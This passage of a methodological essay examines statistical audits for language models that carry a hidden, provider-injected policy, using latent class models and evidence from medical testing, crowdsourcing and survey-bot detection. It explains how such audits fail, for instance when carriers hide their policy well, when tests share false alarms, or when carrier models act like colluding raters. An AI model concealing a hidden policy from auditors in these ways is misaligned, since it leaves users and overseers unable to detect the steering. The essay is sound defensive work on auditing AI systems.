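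Hosting could also change the tests' sensitivity. A provider's own filter may produce stock refusals, while a policy trained into the model may show up only as a slant or an omission. A test that looks for refusals would then detect most carriers in one population and few in the other. Specificity could also differ if third-party hosts add their own safety filters.

In an invented example, tests A and B have their usual error rates on provider-hosted models but only half their usual sensitivity on third-party-hosted models. The auditor solves Hui and Walter's equations, wrongly assuming that each test's error rates are the same for both groups.

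| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, provider-hosted | 50% | 47% |
| Prevalence, third-party-hosted | 10% | 1.8% |
| Sensitivity of A | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Sensitivity of B | 0.70 and 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Specificity of A | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Specificity of B | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The auditor would conclude that third-party-hosted models are nearly free of the policy, when one in ten carries it. Nothing would warn the auditor of the mistake, because six unknowns can fit six numbers exactly. Adding a third population would leave two numbers for checking the fit, but the error rates would have to be the same in that population too.

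Veterinary researchers have found the same bias. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis*, a study of a cattle disease in New Zealand that grouped the animals by island, cites limited simulation work in which the estimated sensitivity moved towards its value in the high-prevalence population. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, on planning a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, warns that a single estimate for vaccinated and unvaccinated animals would be too high for one group and too low for the other if the rates differed. It recommends planning to estimate the rates separately unless there is good reason to think they are similar. This is sound advice for audits too, but following it requires three tests in each population, or more populations within each group.

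A language-model judge can have different error rates for different agents even when it does not know whose work it is grading. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that decided whether AI agents had completed tasks on the web. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the transcripts, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but agents that produce long transcripts would still get lower scores than they deserve. In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same two error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. An audit test that works less well on long replies would likewise have different error rates for two populations of models if one wrote longer replies than the other.

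### Which class is the carriers

The second solution that Hui and Walter had to exclude, in which both skin tests were nearly always wrong, is an example of label switching. Exchanging the two classes does not change the probability of any set of results. The invented example has these two solutions:

| | Prevalence | A: sensitivity / specificity | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.60 / 0.90 |
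| Mirror image | 0.80 | 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.40 |

Swapping the two class labels changes the sign of every J, which leaves the products of two Js unchanged. The product of three Js changes sign, but so does 1 − 2p, so T stays the same. With three classes there are six equivalent solutions, and with four there are 24.

Kadane calls the choice between the two solutions "purely a subjective prior matter". The choice was easy in the chlamydia study because nobody would believe that all four laboratory tests were usually wrong. The usual rule requires each J to be positive. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues give versions for more than two classes in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (2004), such as requiring that members of each class are more likely to get the correct label than any particular wrong one.

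Requiring each J to be positive is less safe in audits, because a peer deviation score flags the non-carriers once carriers are the majority. If 80% of models carry the policy, the mirror-image row could be the true one, and an auditor who followed this rule would wrongly choose the original row. The 169 models that all three tests flagged would then appear almost certain to be carriers, when 168 of them were clean.

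The same reversal can happen when the models are raters. Jaffe and colleagues have to assume that more than half of the classifiers are better than chance, and this assumption would fail on the policy's topic if most of the models carried the policy.

Some tests keep their direction even when most models are carriers. For example, a judge that checks each reply for specific omitted facts should still flag carriers more often than non-carriers. One such test settles the direction of the others, because two tests have a positive covariance only if both flag the same class more often. If a peer deviation score has a negative covariance with the judge's verdicts, it is flagging the non-carriers. The auditor should therefore include at least one test whose direction does not depend on what other models do, rather than assume that the smaller class is the carriers.

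Knowing the true labels of a few items can also improve the prevalence estimate, but when the test is weak, it doesn't always show which class is which. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* revealed the true labels of 5% of the items (five to seven items) in settings where J was about 0.16. The average error in the estimated prevalence fell from 29 percentage points to 3, partly because the researchers chose the labelled items to match the true mix. But when J was not required to be positive, six of the 15 fits still ranked the items in reverse order.

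### Priors when the data cannot decide

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing their beliefs about the parameters before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior. The analyst can therefore get an answer even when the parameters are not identifiable. Kadane considers identifiability a concern for other schools of statistics but not necessarily for Bayesians. Someone who observes only the sum of two unknown quantities, for instance, still learns something about each. Swartz and colleagues disagree, pointing out that even a large sample may not outweigh the prior and that the usual simulation methods can become very slow.

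Gustafson's analysis separates the parameters into a part that determines the distribution of the data and a remainder that does not. As the sample grows, the posterior for the first part concentrates around the true value. Given the first part, the remainder has the same distribution in the posterior as in the prior. In the two-test example, the four counts restrict the prevalence to between 10% and 38%, and within that range the estimate depends on the prior. An auditor who believed that the tests rarely miss carriers would get an estimate near 10%, while one who believed that they rarely raise false alarms would get an estimate near 38%. Testing more models would not resolve this difference.

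A reasonable prior can still be more useful than identifiability. Gustafson simulated 2,000 people and two tests, and estimated the prevalence in two ways. The identifiable analysis divided the people into two populations whose prevalences differed by seven percentage points, and used flat priors, which treat all values as equally likely. The non-identifiable analysis ignored the division and used a rough prior in which every sensitivity and specificity was probably around 0.8.

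| True sensitivities; specificities | Typical error, identifiable with flat priors | Typical error, non-identifiable with rough prior | How often the second method's 80% intervals contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80; 0.75, 0.90 | 6.4 points | 1.9 points | 100% |
| 0.95, 0.90; 0.65, 0.85 | 13.3 points | 7.6 points | 4% |

The rough prior gave smaller errors both times, even though it matched the tests in the bottom row poorly. But its 80% intervals in that row almost never contained the true prevalence, so an auditor who relied on them would be confident in the wrong range.

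Swartz and colleagues argue that when two sets of parameters fit the data equally well, a flat prior gives no basis for choosing between them, so the analyst should use a prior based on real information. For audit tests, this information could come from models with planted policies, if there is reason to think that the tests perform similarly on commercial models. Swartz and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis with several priors and comparing the results. If a model's probability of being a carrier moved from 30% to 90% under equally defensible priors, an auditor would have no grounds for accusing its maker.

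## What happens when errors are not independent

A latent class model assumes that the tests err independently within each class. When they don't, its estimated error rates can be wrong even if there is enough data to determine all of them. For example, if two tests tend to raise false alarms about the same clean language models, the latent class model treats their agreement as evidence that those models carry the hidden policy.

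### Two tests that share false alarms

In the invented example, 500 of the 2,500 language models are carriers and 2,000 are clean. Suppose that 125 of the clean models are unusually cautious on every subject. Tests A and B react to caution, so A flags 80% of these models and B flags 70%, the same rates as for carriers. Test C measures something else, such as whether specific facts are omitted, and flags only 10% of them, the same rate as for other clean models.

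Among the other 1,875 clean models, A flags none and B flags 6%. Across all clean models, the false-positive rates are therefore still 5% for A and 10% for B. But A and B now flag the same 70 clean models, whereas independent errors would have produced an overlap of 10. This adds a covariance of 0.03 between the two tests among clean models.

An auditor who knows nothing about the cautious models would apply the three-test solution as usual. The covariance of A and B is 0.096 instead of 0.072, and the third moment is 0.0192 instead of 0.0216. C's covariances with A and B haven't changed. These values give the following solution.

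| | True value | Estimate assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| A: sensitivity / specificity | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 1.00 |
| B: sensitivity / specificity | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.94 |
| C: sensitivity / specificity | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.90 |

In effect, the latent class model counts the 125 cautious models as carriers along with the 500 real ones, for a total of 625 out of 2,500, or 25%. A and B look better because their shared false alarms about the cautious models now count as correct. C, which errs independently, looks worse because it correctly clears most of the cautious models, and those results now count as misses.

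The effect on individual models is more serious.

| Results of A, B, C | Models | Carriers | Share that are carriers | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 175 | 168 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| + + − | 175 | 112 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| + − + | 75 | 72 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| + − − | 75 | 48 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| − + + | 55 | 42 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| − + − | 145 | 28 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| − − + | 195 | 18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
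| − − − | 1,605 | 12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The latent class model estimates A's false alarm rate as zero, so it assigns all 500 language models that A flagged a probability of 1 of being carriers, but 100 of them are clean. For a language model that A and B flagged and C cleared, the true probability of being a carrier is 0.64.

The auditor could not detect the error from the data, because the wrong estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly. Testing more models would only make the auditor more confident in these estimates. A specificity of exactly 1.00 might look suspicious, but if the shared false alarms had added a covariance of 0.02 instead of 0.03, the estimate would have been 0.98, which is believable for a good test.

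In the most extreme case, which Pepe and Janes also consider, three tests always give the same result. If the auditor ran test B three times and got identical results each time, the latent class model would estimate that all three tests are perfect and that prevalence is 22%, even though 36% of the models that B flags are clean.

Shared errors can also make a redundant test look useful. In simulations, *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* found that a latent class model that ignored the dependence between two tests overestimated how much the second one added to the first.

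### Rival explanations of the same counts

An auditor who suspects that A and B share errors could add this to the latent class model. But that adds an eighth unknown, and the data still provide only seven independent numbers. Each row of the following table gives a different set of values for the unknowns that reproduces the eight counts above exactly.

| Assumption about A and B | Prevalence | A: sensitivity / specificity | B | C | Probability for a model flagged by A and B only |
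|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They share many false alarms | 11% | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0 |
| They share some false alarms (the truth) | 20% | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.64 |
| They err independently | 25% | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.94 | 0.50 / 0.90 | 1.00 |
| They catch and miss the same carriers | 40% | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 0.94 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every prevalence between 11% and 40% fits the data equally well under some assumption about how the errors of A and B are related. The 175 models that A and B flagged and C cleared could all be carriers or all be clean.

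With more tests, the rival explanations no longer fit identically, but they can still be very hard to tell apart. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that when a model allows for dependence between medical tests, assuming the wrong kind of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With only a few tests, comparing the likelihoods may not reveal which kind is right. Their large-sample results show that the problem is general and not limited to small studies. An auditor who allows for dependence therefore also needs some outside reason to prefer one form of it.

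### Hearing tests compared with a gold standard

Hui and Walter's estimates for the two tuberculosis skin tests came close to the miss rates in culture-proven patients. Pepe and Janes got much worse estimates with data from 666 people who took three tests for hearing impairment and whose true status was known from a gold standard. They fitted a latent class model to the three tests alone and then compared its estimates with the truth.

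| Test | False-positive rate, estimated / true | Share of cases missed, estimated / true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% / 40.1% | 15.9% / 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% / 36.0% | 23.8% / 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% / 53.7% | 10.2% / 24.9% |

All six estimates were too low. Test 1 raised false alarms about three times as often as the latent class model implied. The estimated prevalence was 54%, but the true prevalence was 42%.

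The latent class model's probabilities for individuals were also far too extreme. Of the 207 people who tested positive on all three tests, it implied that only one or two were unimpaired, but 76 were. Of the 162 who tested negative on all three, it implied that one or two were impaired, but 38 were. An auditor who made the same mistake with language models would have wrongly concluded, with 99% confidence, that 76 clean models carried a hidden policy.

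Because Pepe and Janes knew the true status, they could test whether the errors were independent, and the errors clearly weren't. Judging from the gold-standard figures, hearing impairment accounts for only about a seventh of the covariance between any two of the tests, and shared errors account for the rest. Impairment could not have produced much agreement because the tests were weak, each flagging impaired people only 21 to 27 percentage points more often than unimpaired people. This is worrying for audits, because tests for hidden policies may be weak too.

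### Looking for shared errors in the data

Three tests in one population leave no spare numbers for checking the assumption, but four tests leave six, which an analyst can use to check the fit. A goodness-of-fit test compares the observed number of subjects with each pattern of results (O) with the number that the fitted latent class model predicts (E). The most common version adds up the discrepancies over all the patterns:

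χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

A large total suggests that an assumption is wrong. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) simulated data based on three real medical studies to see how well tests of model fit detect dependent errors. At the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies, the tests often lacked the power to detect dependence large enough to matter.

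The standard versions also became unreliable when many patterns had few subjects. This would affect almost any audit. Four tests give 16 possible patterns, for example, so an audit of 40 language models would average only 2.5 models per pattern. Van Smeden and colleagues got better results with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates many datasets from the fitted latent class model and checks how often they fit as badly as the real data. The bootstrap corrects the threshold for a bad fit, but it doesn't make up for the limited information in a sample of 40 models.

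Even when a check finds a problem, it may point to the wrong tests. Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to catch and miss the same patients. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 scenarios, which varied in prevalence, sample size, test accuracy and strength of dependence. They then fitted a latent class model that assumed independence and looked for signs that this assumption was wrong.

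The residual correlation plot shows, for each pair of tests, the difference between the observed correlation and the one the latent class model predicts. Analysts use it to decide which tests are dependent. In one evaluation, the plot correctly flagged tests 1 and 2 as dependent in 12% of datasets, but it flagged tests 3 and 4, whose errors were independent, in 65%. When the dependence was stronger, the plot picked out the right pair less often and the wrong pair more often.

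Okkaoglu and colleagues explain this with a case in which all four tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Tests 1 and 2 share errors, so they agree on 87% of patients, while every other pair agrees on 82%. Fitting the latent class model gives priority to matching the pair that agrees most. The model therefore overestimates the accuracy of tests 1 and 2, which brings their predicted agreement to 86%. It also underestimates the accuracy of tests 3 and 4, which keeps the rest of the fit reasonable but lowers their predicted agreement to 79%. The discrepancy then appears between tests 3 and 4, and an auditor who added a dependence term for those two would be correcting the wrong pair.

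The plots worked as intended in some scenarios where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2. But the estimates in those scenarios were close to correct anyway, so the auditor had little need for a warning.

General checks of fit did better than checks of particular pairs. The χ² test detected a problem in 68% of datasets overall and 51% of those with 500 patients. But the datasets that passed could still give misleading estimates. Across all scenarios, the latent class model typically overestimated the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 by about nine percentage points, and in the worst cases by about 40. Its 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, that rate fell to about 5%, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value.

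These simulations had only one dependent pair of tests, and several scenarios used tests that few doctors would accept. Real dependence is probably more complicated and seems unlikely to be easier to locate.

Errors can also be dependent because the analyst left out a class, as with the 125 cautious models. Tests A, B and C err independently within each of the three groups (carriers, cautious clean models and ordinary clean models), and their errors become dependent only when the analyst combines the two clean groups. Schofield et al. (2021), in *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, studied this problem using rapid tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, in Tanzania. They fitted the usual two-class model to situations with additional hidden classes. Goodness-of-fit checks could not routinely detect the extra classes, but leaving them out substantially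 biased the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence.

Readers of medical studies often can't tell whether this has happened. The systematic review *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) found that too few studies reported how well their latent class model fit the data or gave adequate outside evidence for its conclusions.

### The class that best explains the agreement

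The cautious models illustrate a more basic difficulty, which is that a latent class model has no definition of a carrier. It finds the division into two groups that best explains why the tests agree, and the auditor then names one of the groups "carriers". In the example, that group would be better described as models that tend to set off A and B.

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, shows what follows from this, building on an argument that Uebersax published in 1988. Let s be a test's sensitivity for the class that the latent class model finds, and f its false-positive rate outside that class. Suppose that a share r of the truly clean models belong to the found class. Then the test's true false-positive rate is a weighted average:

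true false-positive rate = (1 − r)·f + r·s

For an informative test, s is larger than f, so the average can't be lower than f. The same reasoning applies to missed carriers, so both estimated error rates are either right or too low.

In the running example, 125 of the 2,000 clean models are in the found class, so r is 0.0625. For test A, the formula gives 0.9375 × 0 + 0.0625 × 0.80 = 0.05, which is its actual false-positive rate. For test B, it gives 0.9375 × 0.06 + 0.0625 × 0.70 = 0.10, which is also correct.

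Test C doesn't follow this rule for missed carriers. The latent class model estimated its sensitivity at 0.50, below the true value of 0.60. The argument assumes that once we know which of the found classes a model belongs to, whether it is really a carrier has no further effect on its test results. This holds for A and B, which can't tell cautious models from carriers, but not for C, which can. A latent class model is therefore likely to make tests that respond to the trait it has found look better than they are, and it may make a test that responds to the policy itself look worse. Spencer also constructs a case in which the latent class model greatly overstates a false-positive rate because another characteristic of the subject determines the test result.

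Spencer discusses a survey that is a particularly close parallel to an audit. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade, and checked the answers against the registrar's records. The latent class model estimated that the first question missed 2% of the people with a bad grade and the third missed 1%, but the records showed that each missed about a quarter. People who had forgotten or wanted to hide a bad grade probably denied it consistently, so the model counted them among those who never had one, and the class it found was roughly the people who admit to a bad grade.

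Carriers that hide their policy well would have the same effect. Suppose a quarter of carriers give the same results as clean models on every test, and a test flags 80% of the other carriers and 5% of clean models. The test's true sensitivity is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.61. The latent class model would estimate it at 0.80 and would also leave the hidden quarter out of its prevalence estimate. Adding more tests would not help if the same carriers gave the same results as clean models on those too.

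Sometimes the true class can be defined in more than one way. Spencer's other main example is criminal trials, where researchers have used latent class models to estimate how often judges and juries reach the wrong verdict. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution couldn't prove it, the correct verdict is "guilty" in fact and "not guilty" in law. We can't tell from the pattern of agreement between judge and jury which of these the latent class represents. Similarly, a latent class of evasive language models could include both carriers and models that learned to be evasive from censored training text.

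Spencer divides the total error in an estimate into three parts. Sampling error comes from having a limited number of subjects, and it is the only part that testing more language models reduces. Non-sampling error comes from problems such as a misspecified statistical model. Invalidity, as Spencer calls it, is the difference between the error rate for the latent class and the error rate for the true class.

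### The case for using latent class models anyway

Pepe and Janes wrote in a 2005 working paper that "one cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis as being scientific". They argued that if doctors have no clinical definition of a disease, a test's accuracy for that disease isn't well defined either. This objection applies less to hidden policies, because an injected policy does have a definition. They also objected that the data can't fully test the method's assumptions, which is just as true of audits.

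Defenders of latent class methods reply that the alternatives are often no better. Treating one imperfect test as the truth distorts the estimated error rates of the other, as it did with the tuberculosis tests. In an example from Keddie's doctoral thesis (2024), this makes a new test with 80% sensitivity appear to have a sensitivity of 48%.

Analysts can combine several imperfect tests into a composite reference standard, for example by taking the majority verdict. Another thesis, *diagnostic research in the absence of a gold standard*, found that this can cause large biases, but it also advised caution about latent class analysis. Keddie notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends methods based on latent class models for evaluating tests when the reference standard is imperfect.

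The hearing data support the defenders on this narrower point. Treating the majority verdict of the three hearing tests as the truth gives test 1 a false-positive rate of 10%. The latent class estimate was 13%, and the true rate was 40%. Both estimates are far too low because both methods rely on the same misleading agreement between tests. The latent class model came slightly closer, which is a reason to prefer it to a vote, but its error is still too large for its answer to be trusted.

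A second reply is that independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* applied a latent class model to laboratory tests for a genetic variant. It argues that errors are less likely to be correlated when laboratories use different methods, and it found no convincing evidence of correlation. With more than three tests, an analyst can add correlation terms and check whether the fit improves. A negative result from this check is weak evidence of independence, given what Albert and Dodd and the later simulations found. An argument based on how the tests work is stronger. Audits would need their own version of that argument, which would be harder to make for tests that rely on similar language-model judges.

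The dispute hasn't been settled. *Statistics in Medicine* published two commentaries on the paper by Schofield et al., along with a rejoinder. Albert, who had helped raise the problem of rival dependence models 17 years earlier, wrote one of the commentaries, titled *Continued controversy in using latent class models for estimating diagnostic accuracy*.

Pepe and Janes softened their position in the published version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), which concludes that analysts must carefully justify their assumptions about dependence, using a clear definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the tests work. I think audits should meet the same standard. Before relying on agreement between two audit tests, an auditor should ask what innocent characteristic, such as caution, brevity or an unusual writing style, could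 trigger both, and include some clean models that have it.

According to the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd later found that gold-standard results for even a small percentage of subjects made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

In the running example, the latent class model gives each of the 175 models flagged by A and B but cleared by C a 100% probability of being a carrier, but 36% of them are clean. An auditor who could establish the truth about ten of these, chosen at random, would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one clean model and discovering the mistake. For commercial models, establishing the truth might require the maker's cooperation or a leaked system prompt. A test set of models with and without planted policies is easier to obtain, but it would reveal the problem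 only if some of its clean models were as cautious as the 125 in the example.

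## The record on crowdsourced labels

Crowdsourcing offers many chances to check latent class methods against known answers. Researchers pay online workers a few cents to label images or sentences, collect several labels for each item, and have to combine them. Experts have already supplied the correct answers for some of these items.

Most of these checks measure how often a method recovers the right label for each item, and the others measure whether it can pick out the unusual raters. An auditor who uses language models as raters cares more about the second ability, because a carrier would be one of the unusual raters. A method can have the first ability without the second. If nine good raters and one bad one label every item, a simple vote will get nearly every label right without identifying the bad rater.

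### Anaesthetists and dentists

Dawid and Skene illustrated their model with ratings that nobody could check. Five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart, for a total of 315 ratings. The model uses these ratings to estimate 63 numbers: 12 for each anaesthetist's error matrix and three for the shares of patients in the four categories.

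Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model with Bayesian methods and found that all five anaesthetists were fairly accurate and that most errors were by one point on the scale. The rarest category held only three or four patients, about 8% of the total, so each anaesthetist's error rates for that category depend on a few forms. With so little data, the EM algorithm often gives estimates of exactly 0 or 1, which is why Pullin and colleagues prefer the Bayesian version.

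The Bayesian fit left almost no doubt about the category of 40 of the 45 patients. That confidence is hard to evaluate without an outside check. It also depends on the assumption that the first anaesthetist's ratings, three of the seven for each patient, are independent given the patient's true category. Someone who misjudges a form once may well misjudge it the same way a few weeks later.

The other dataset that Pullin and colleagues analyse shows how the model treats an unusual rater. Five dentists judged from X-rays whether teeth were decayed. All five called 1,880 teeth healthy. On another 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. The fourth dentist was alone in reporting decay on 43 teeth, and the third on 23. The model estimated that the fifth dentist was much better at recognising decayed teeth than healthy ones, and that the reverse was true of the other four.

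The fifth dentist clearly behaves differently, but the X-ray ratings can't show who is wrong. The fifth dentist might be reporting decay that isn't there, or the other four might be missing early decay. An auditor who found one language model with an unusual error matrix would have the same problem.

### When a vote is enough

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, compared paid non-experts with experts on five language tasks. They bought 21,690 labels for $25.82, ten for each item. A simple majority vote was right 94% of the time about which of two events in a text happened first. It was right 89.7% of the time about whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which experts agree with each other 91% to 96% of the time. The vote matched the answer key on the meaning of "president" in 176 of 177 passages, and the key was wrong about the other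 one.

Snow and colleagues then replaced the vote with Dawid and Skene's model of raters, which gives more weight to more accurate workers. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the order of events. But they estimated each worker's error rates from items with known correct answers, so the gains show how much good estimates help and are no evidence that agreement alone can supply them.

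Five years later, Sheshadri and Lease, in *SQUARE*, assembled a benchmark of ten crowdsourced datasets with known answers, three of them from Snow and colleagues. They compared majority voting with six other methods, including the Dawid–Skene model and one method that needs known answers for training. The table below gives the accuracy of majority voting on each dataset. I calculated the labels per item from the paper's totals.

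| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "president" | 10 | 99.6% |
| Order of two events | 10 | 93.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 91.9% |
| How adult a website is (four categories) | 10 | 88.1% |
| Whether a photo shows a duck | 39 | 75.9% |
| Whether a face is smiling | 8 | 72.3% |
| Whether a tweet is positive or negative | 5 | 69.6% |
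| Whether a paid task is spam | 23 | 66.0% |
| Relevance of a web page (three categories) | 6 | 64.9% |
| Relevance of a web page (two categories) | 6 | 64.8% |

In the top rows, no method has much room to improve on the vote. On the duck photos, the vote was only 75.9% accurate, even with 39 labels per photo. If each worker had been right 65% of the time and had erred independently, the vote would have been right on about 97% of the photos. Either the workers were right only about 56% of the time, barely better than chance, or many of them mistook the same other birds for ducks. I think the second explanation is more likely, and it would be a problem for any method that assumes independent errors.

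Sheshadri and Lease also tested the methods on noisier workers. They replaced the real labels with simulated ones, each matching the answer key with a probability chosen for that worker. This makes the errors independent by construction, so these experiments leave out the correlated errors that probably affected the duck photos.

Majority voting has also done well in later comparisons. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) examined datasets with at least five labels per item and mostly good workers, and found that most more elaborate methods did worse than a majority vote. Only the new method it proposed beat the vote by a statistically significant margin. Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods on five datasets in 2017 and found that none was consistently the best.

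A small calculation shows why the results vary. If five raters are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 99.1% of the time, and no weighting can do better because the raters are equally accurate. If instead one rater is right 95% of the time and the other four only 60%, the majority is right 80% of the time, while following the best rater alone gives 95%. Latent class methods can help most when the raters differ a lot in accuracy and the analyst has enough labels to learn which ones are good.

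### What the guarantees assume

Mathematical guarantees for these methods also concern crowds whose raters differ in accuracy. Suppose a tenth of the raters always answer yes-or-no questions correctly and the rest toss coins. A majority vote would need more than 500 labels per item to be right 99% of the time. Someone who knew which raters were good would need only 38, because at least one of those labels would very likely come from a good rater.

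Karger, Oh and Shah proved in 2011 that an iterative method can come within a constant factor of the ideal number of labels without knowing in advance who the good raters are. Their proof assumes that

- raters receive items at random,
- each rater has the same chance of being right on every item,
- raters err independently, and
- raters are better than chance on average.

Carriers would violate two of these assumptions, because they tend to depart from the usual answer on the same few prompts.

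Zhang and colleagues use a spectral method to give EM a better starting point. Their guarantee is closer to what an auditor needs because it covers the raters' full error matrices as well as the labels. But it also requires independent errors and a single error matrix for each rater, so it doesn't cover a group of carriers either.

### Spammers

A crowdsourcing company wants to find bad workers so it can stop paying them. The worst are usually spammers, who answer without looking at the item. Raykar and Yu (2012) defined a spammer as a rater whose labels are unrelated to the true class. A spammer's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is therefore zero, and raters can be ranked by how far their J is from zero.

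*An Evaluation of Aggregation Techniques in Crowdsourcing* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) compares seven methods of combining labels by simulating five types of worker. The J column below follows from the ranges used in those simulations.

| Type of worker | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Normal | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
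| Sloppy | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.8 to −0.2 |
| Random spammer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Uniform spammer, mostly answers yes | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Uniform spammer, mostly answers no | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

A rater with a strongly negative J does no harm if the method can recognise it. A rater who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, because the analyst can reverse the answers. The formula that Snow and colleagues used counts such raters' votes negatively. Sheshadri and Lease point out that a majority vote can't make this correction without some known answers, and that the Dawid–Skene model can represent a rater who is perfect on one class and always wrong on the other.

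A carrier would not look like any of the bad types. In the earlier example with 500 prompts, a clean model declined 5% of the 400 prompts that models usually answer, and a carrier declined 7.75%. If both also decline 95% of the other 100 prompts, the clean model's J is 0.90 and the carrier's is 0.87, so both would count as experts. A score designed to find raters who ignore the question will miss the carrier because the carrier handles nearly every prompt well.

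Language models have one advantage over paid workers as raters. An auditor can ask every model every prompt, so sparse data need not be a problem. Many of the workers in Snow and colleagues' sentence task, by contrast, labelled only the minimum of 20 items. For a worker whose true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 20 items has a standard error of nine percentage points, even when the correct answers are known.

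### Bots in an opinion survey

The closest test I know of to finding carriers comes from survey research. In *Automated Bot Detection Using Bayesian Latent Class Models in Online Surveys*, Roman, Brandt and Miller (2022) looked for respondents who fill in questionnaires for money without regard to their content. They use "bots" for both automated programs and people in "click farms". The questions were about opinions, so they had no correct answers. The model assigned each respondent to a latent class, as an audit would assign each language model.

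The method fits one model to the human class and another to the bot class. Human answers depend on underlying attitudes, so someone who agrees with one nationalist statement will tend to agree with others, while bot answers don't depend on attitudes. It also calculates how much each respondent's answers vary among questions about the same attitude, and uses this to predict who is a bot.

In simulations with 200 to 800 respondents, of whom 10% to 50% were bots, the method's average sensitivity was at least 96% and its average specificity at least 97%. However, the simulated bots picked their answers uniformly at random, which matches the method's assumption about bots. The fitting procedure also needed enough data to converge. It did so in only 30% of runs with 200 respondents, half of them bots, and six attitudes to measure.

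The test on real data used 395 respondents to a survey about authoritarianism, nationalism and attitudes to social hierarchy. Roman and colleagues treated 159 of them as known bots because each shared an internet address or location with another respondent. They report a sensitivity of 71.07% and a specificity of 95.34%.

The method appears to have found 113 of the 159 known bots (71.07%) and cleared 225 of the other 236 respondents (95.34%). It therefore missed 46 known bots, or 29%, and flagged 11 respondents who were not known to be bots. The paper's results section describes this as finding nearly all the known bots, and its discussion also treats 95% as the detection rate for bots. But no whole numbers of respondents would give a 95.34% detection rate for the known bots and a 71.07% clearance rate for the others.

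This is still a good result for a method with no answer key, since 113 of the 124 respondents it flagged were known bots. Some of the other 11 may also have been bots, but with unique addresses. But sensitivity fell from nearly 100% in the simulations to 71% on real data, and an auditor should expect a similar drop.

Roman and colleagues warn that without restrictions on how each class answers, the classes could reflect any difference between respondents. They could restrict the bot class because they had a clear idea of how bots answer. An auditor would need an equally clear idea of how carriers answer, which is much easier to form when the auditor already suspects a particular policy.

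Reversed questions were also valuable. Four of the questions about social hierarchy were worded in the opposite direction to the rest. These four appeared only weakly related to the attitude they were supposed to measure when the analysis ignored bots, with standardised loadings of 0.30 to 0.40, but the loadings rose to between 0.90 and 0.92 when it allowed for bots. A respondent who strongly agrees with a statement and its opposite is probably not reading. An auditor could write similar pairs of prompts, for example by asking for the same judgement about the model's own provider and about a competitor.

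Roman and colleagues expect the method to work until bots can convincingly answer like people. They also know of no reasonable way to separate bots from careless humans without strong assumptions. Carriers are hard to detect for both reasons. They answer like ordinary models on most prompts, and on the rest they may look like models with an unintended tendency.

### Colluding raters

Spammers and bots mostly produce noise, but raters who coordinate their answers can do much more damage. Models that carry the same policy answer like coordinated raters on the policy's topic because they all follow the same rule, even though they never communicate.

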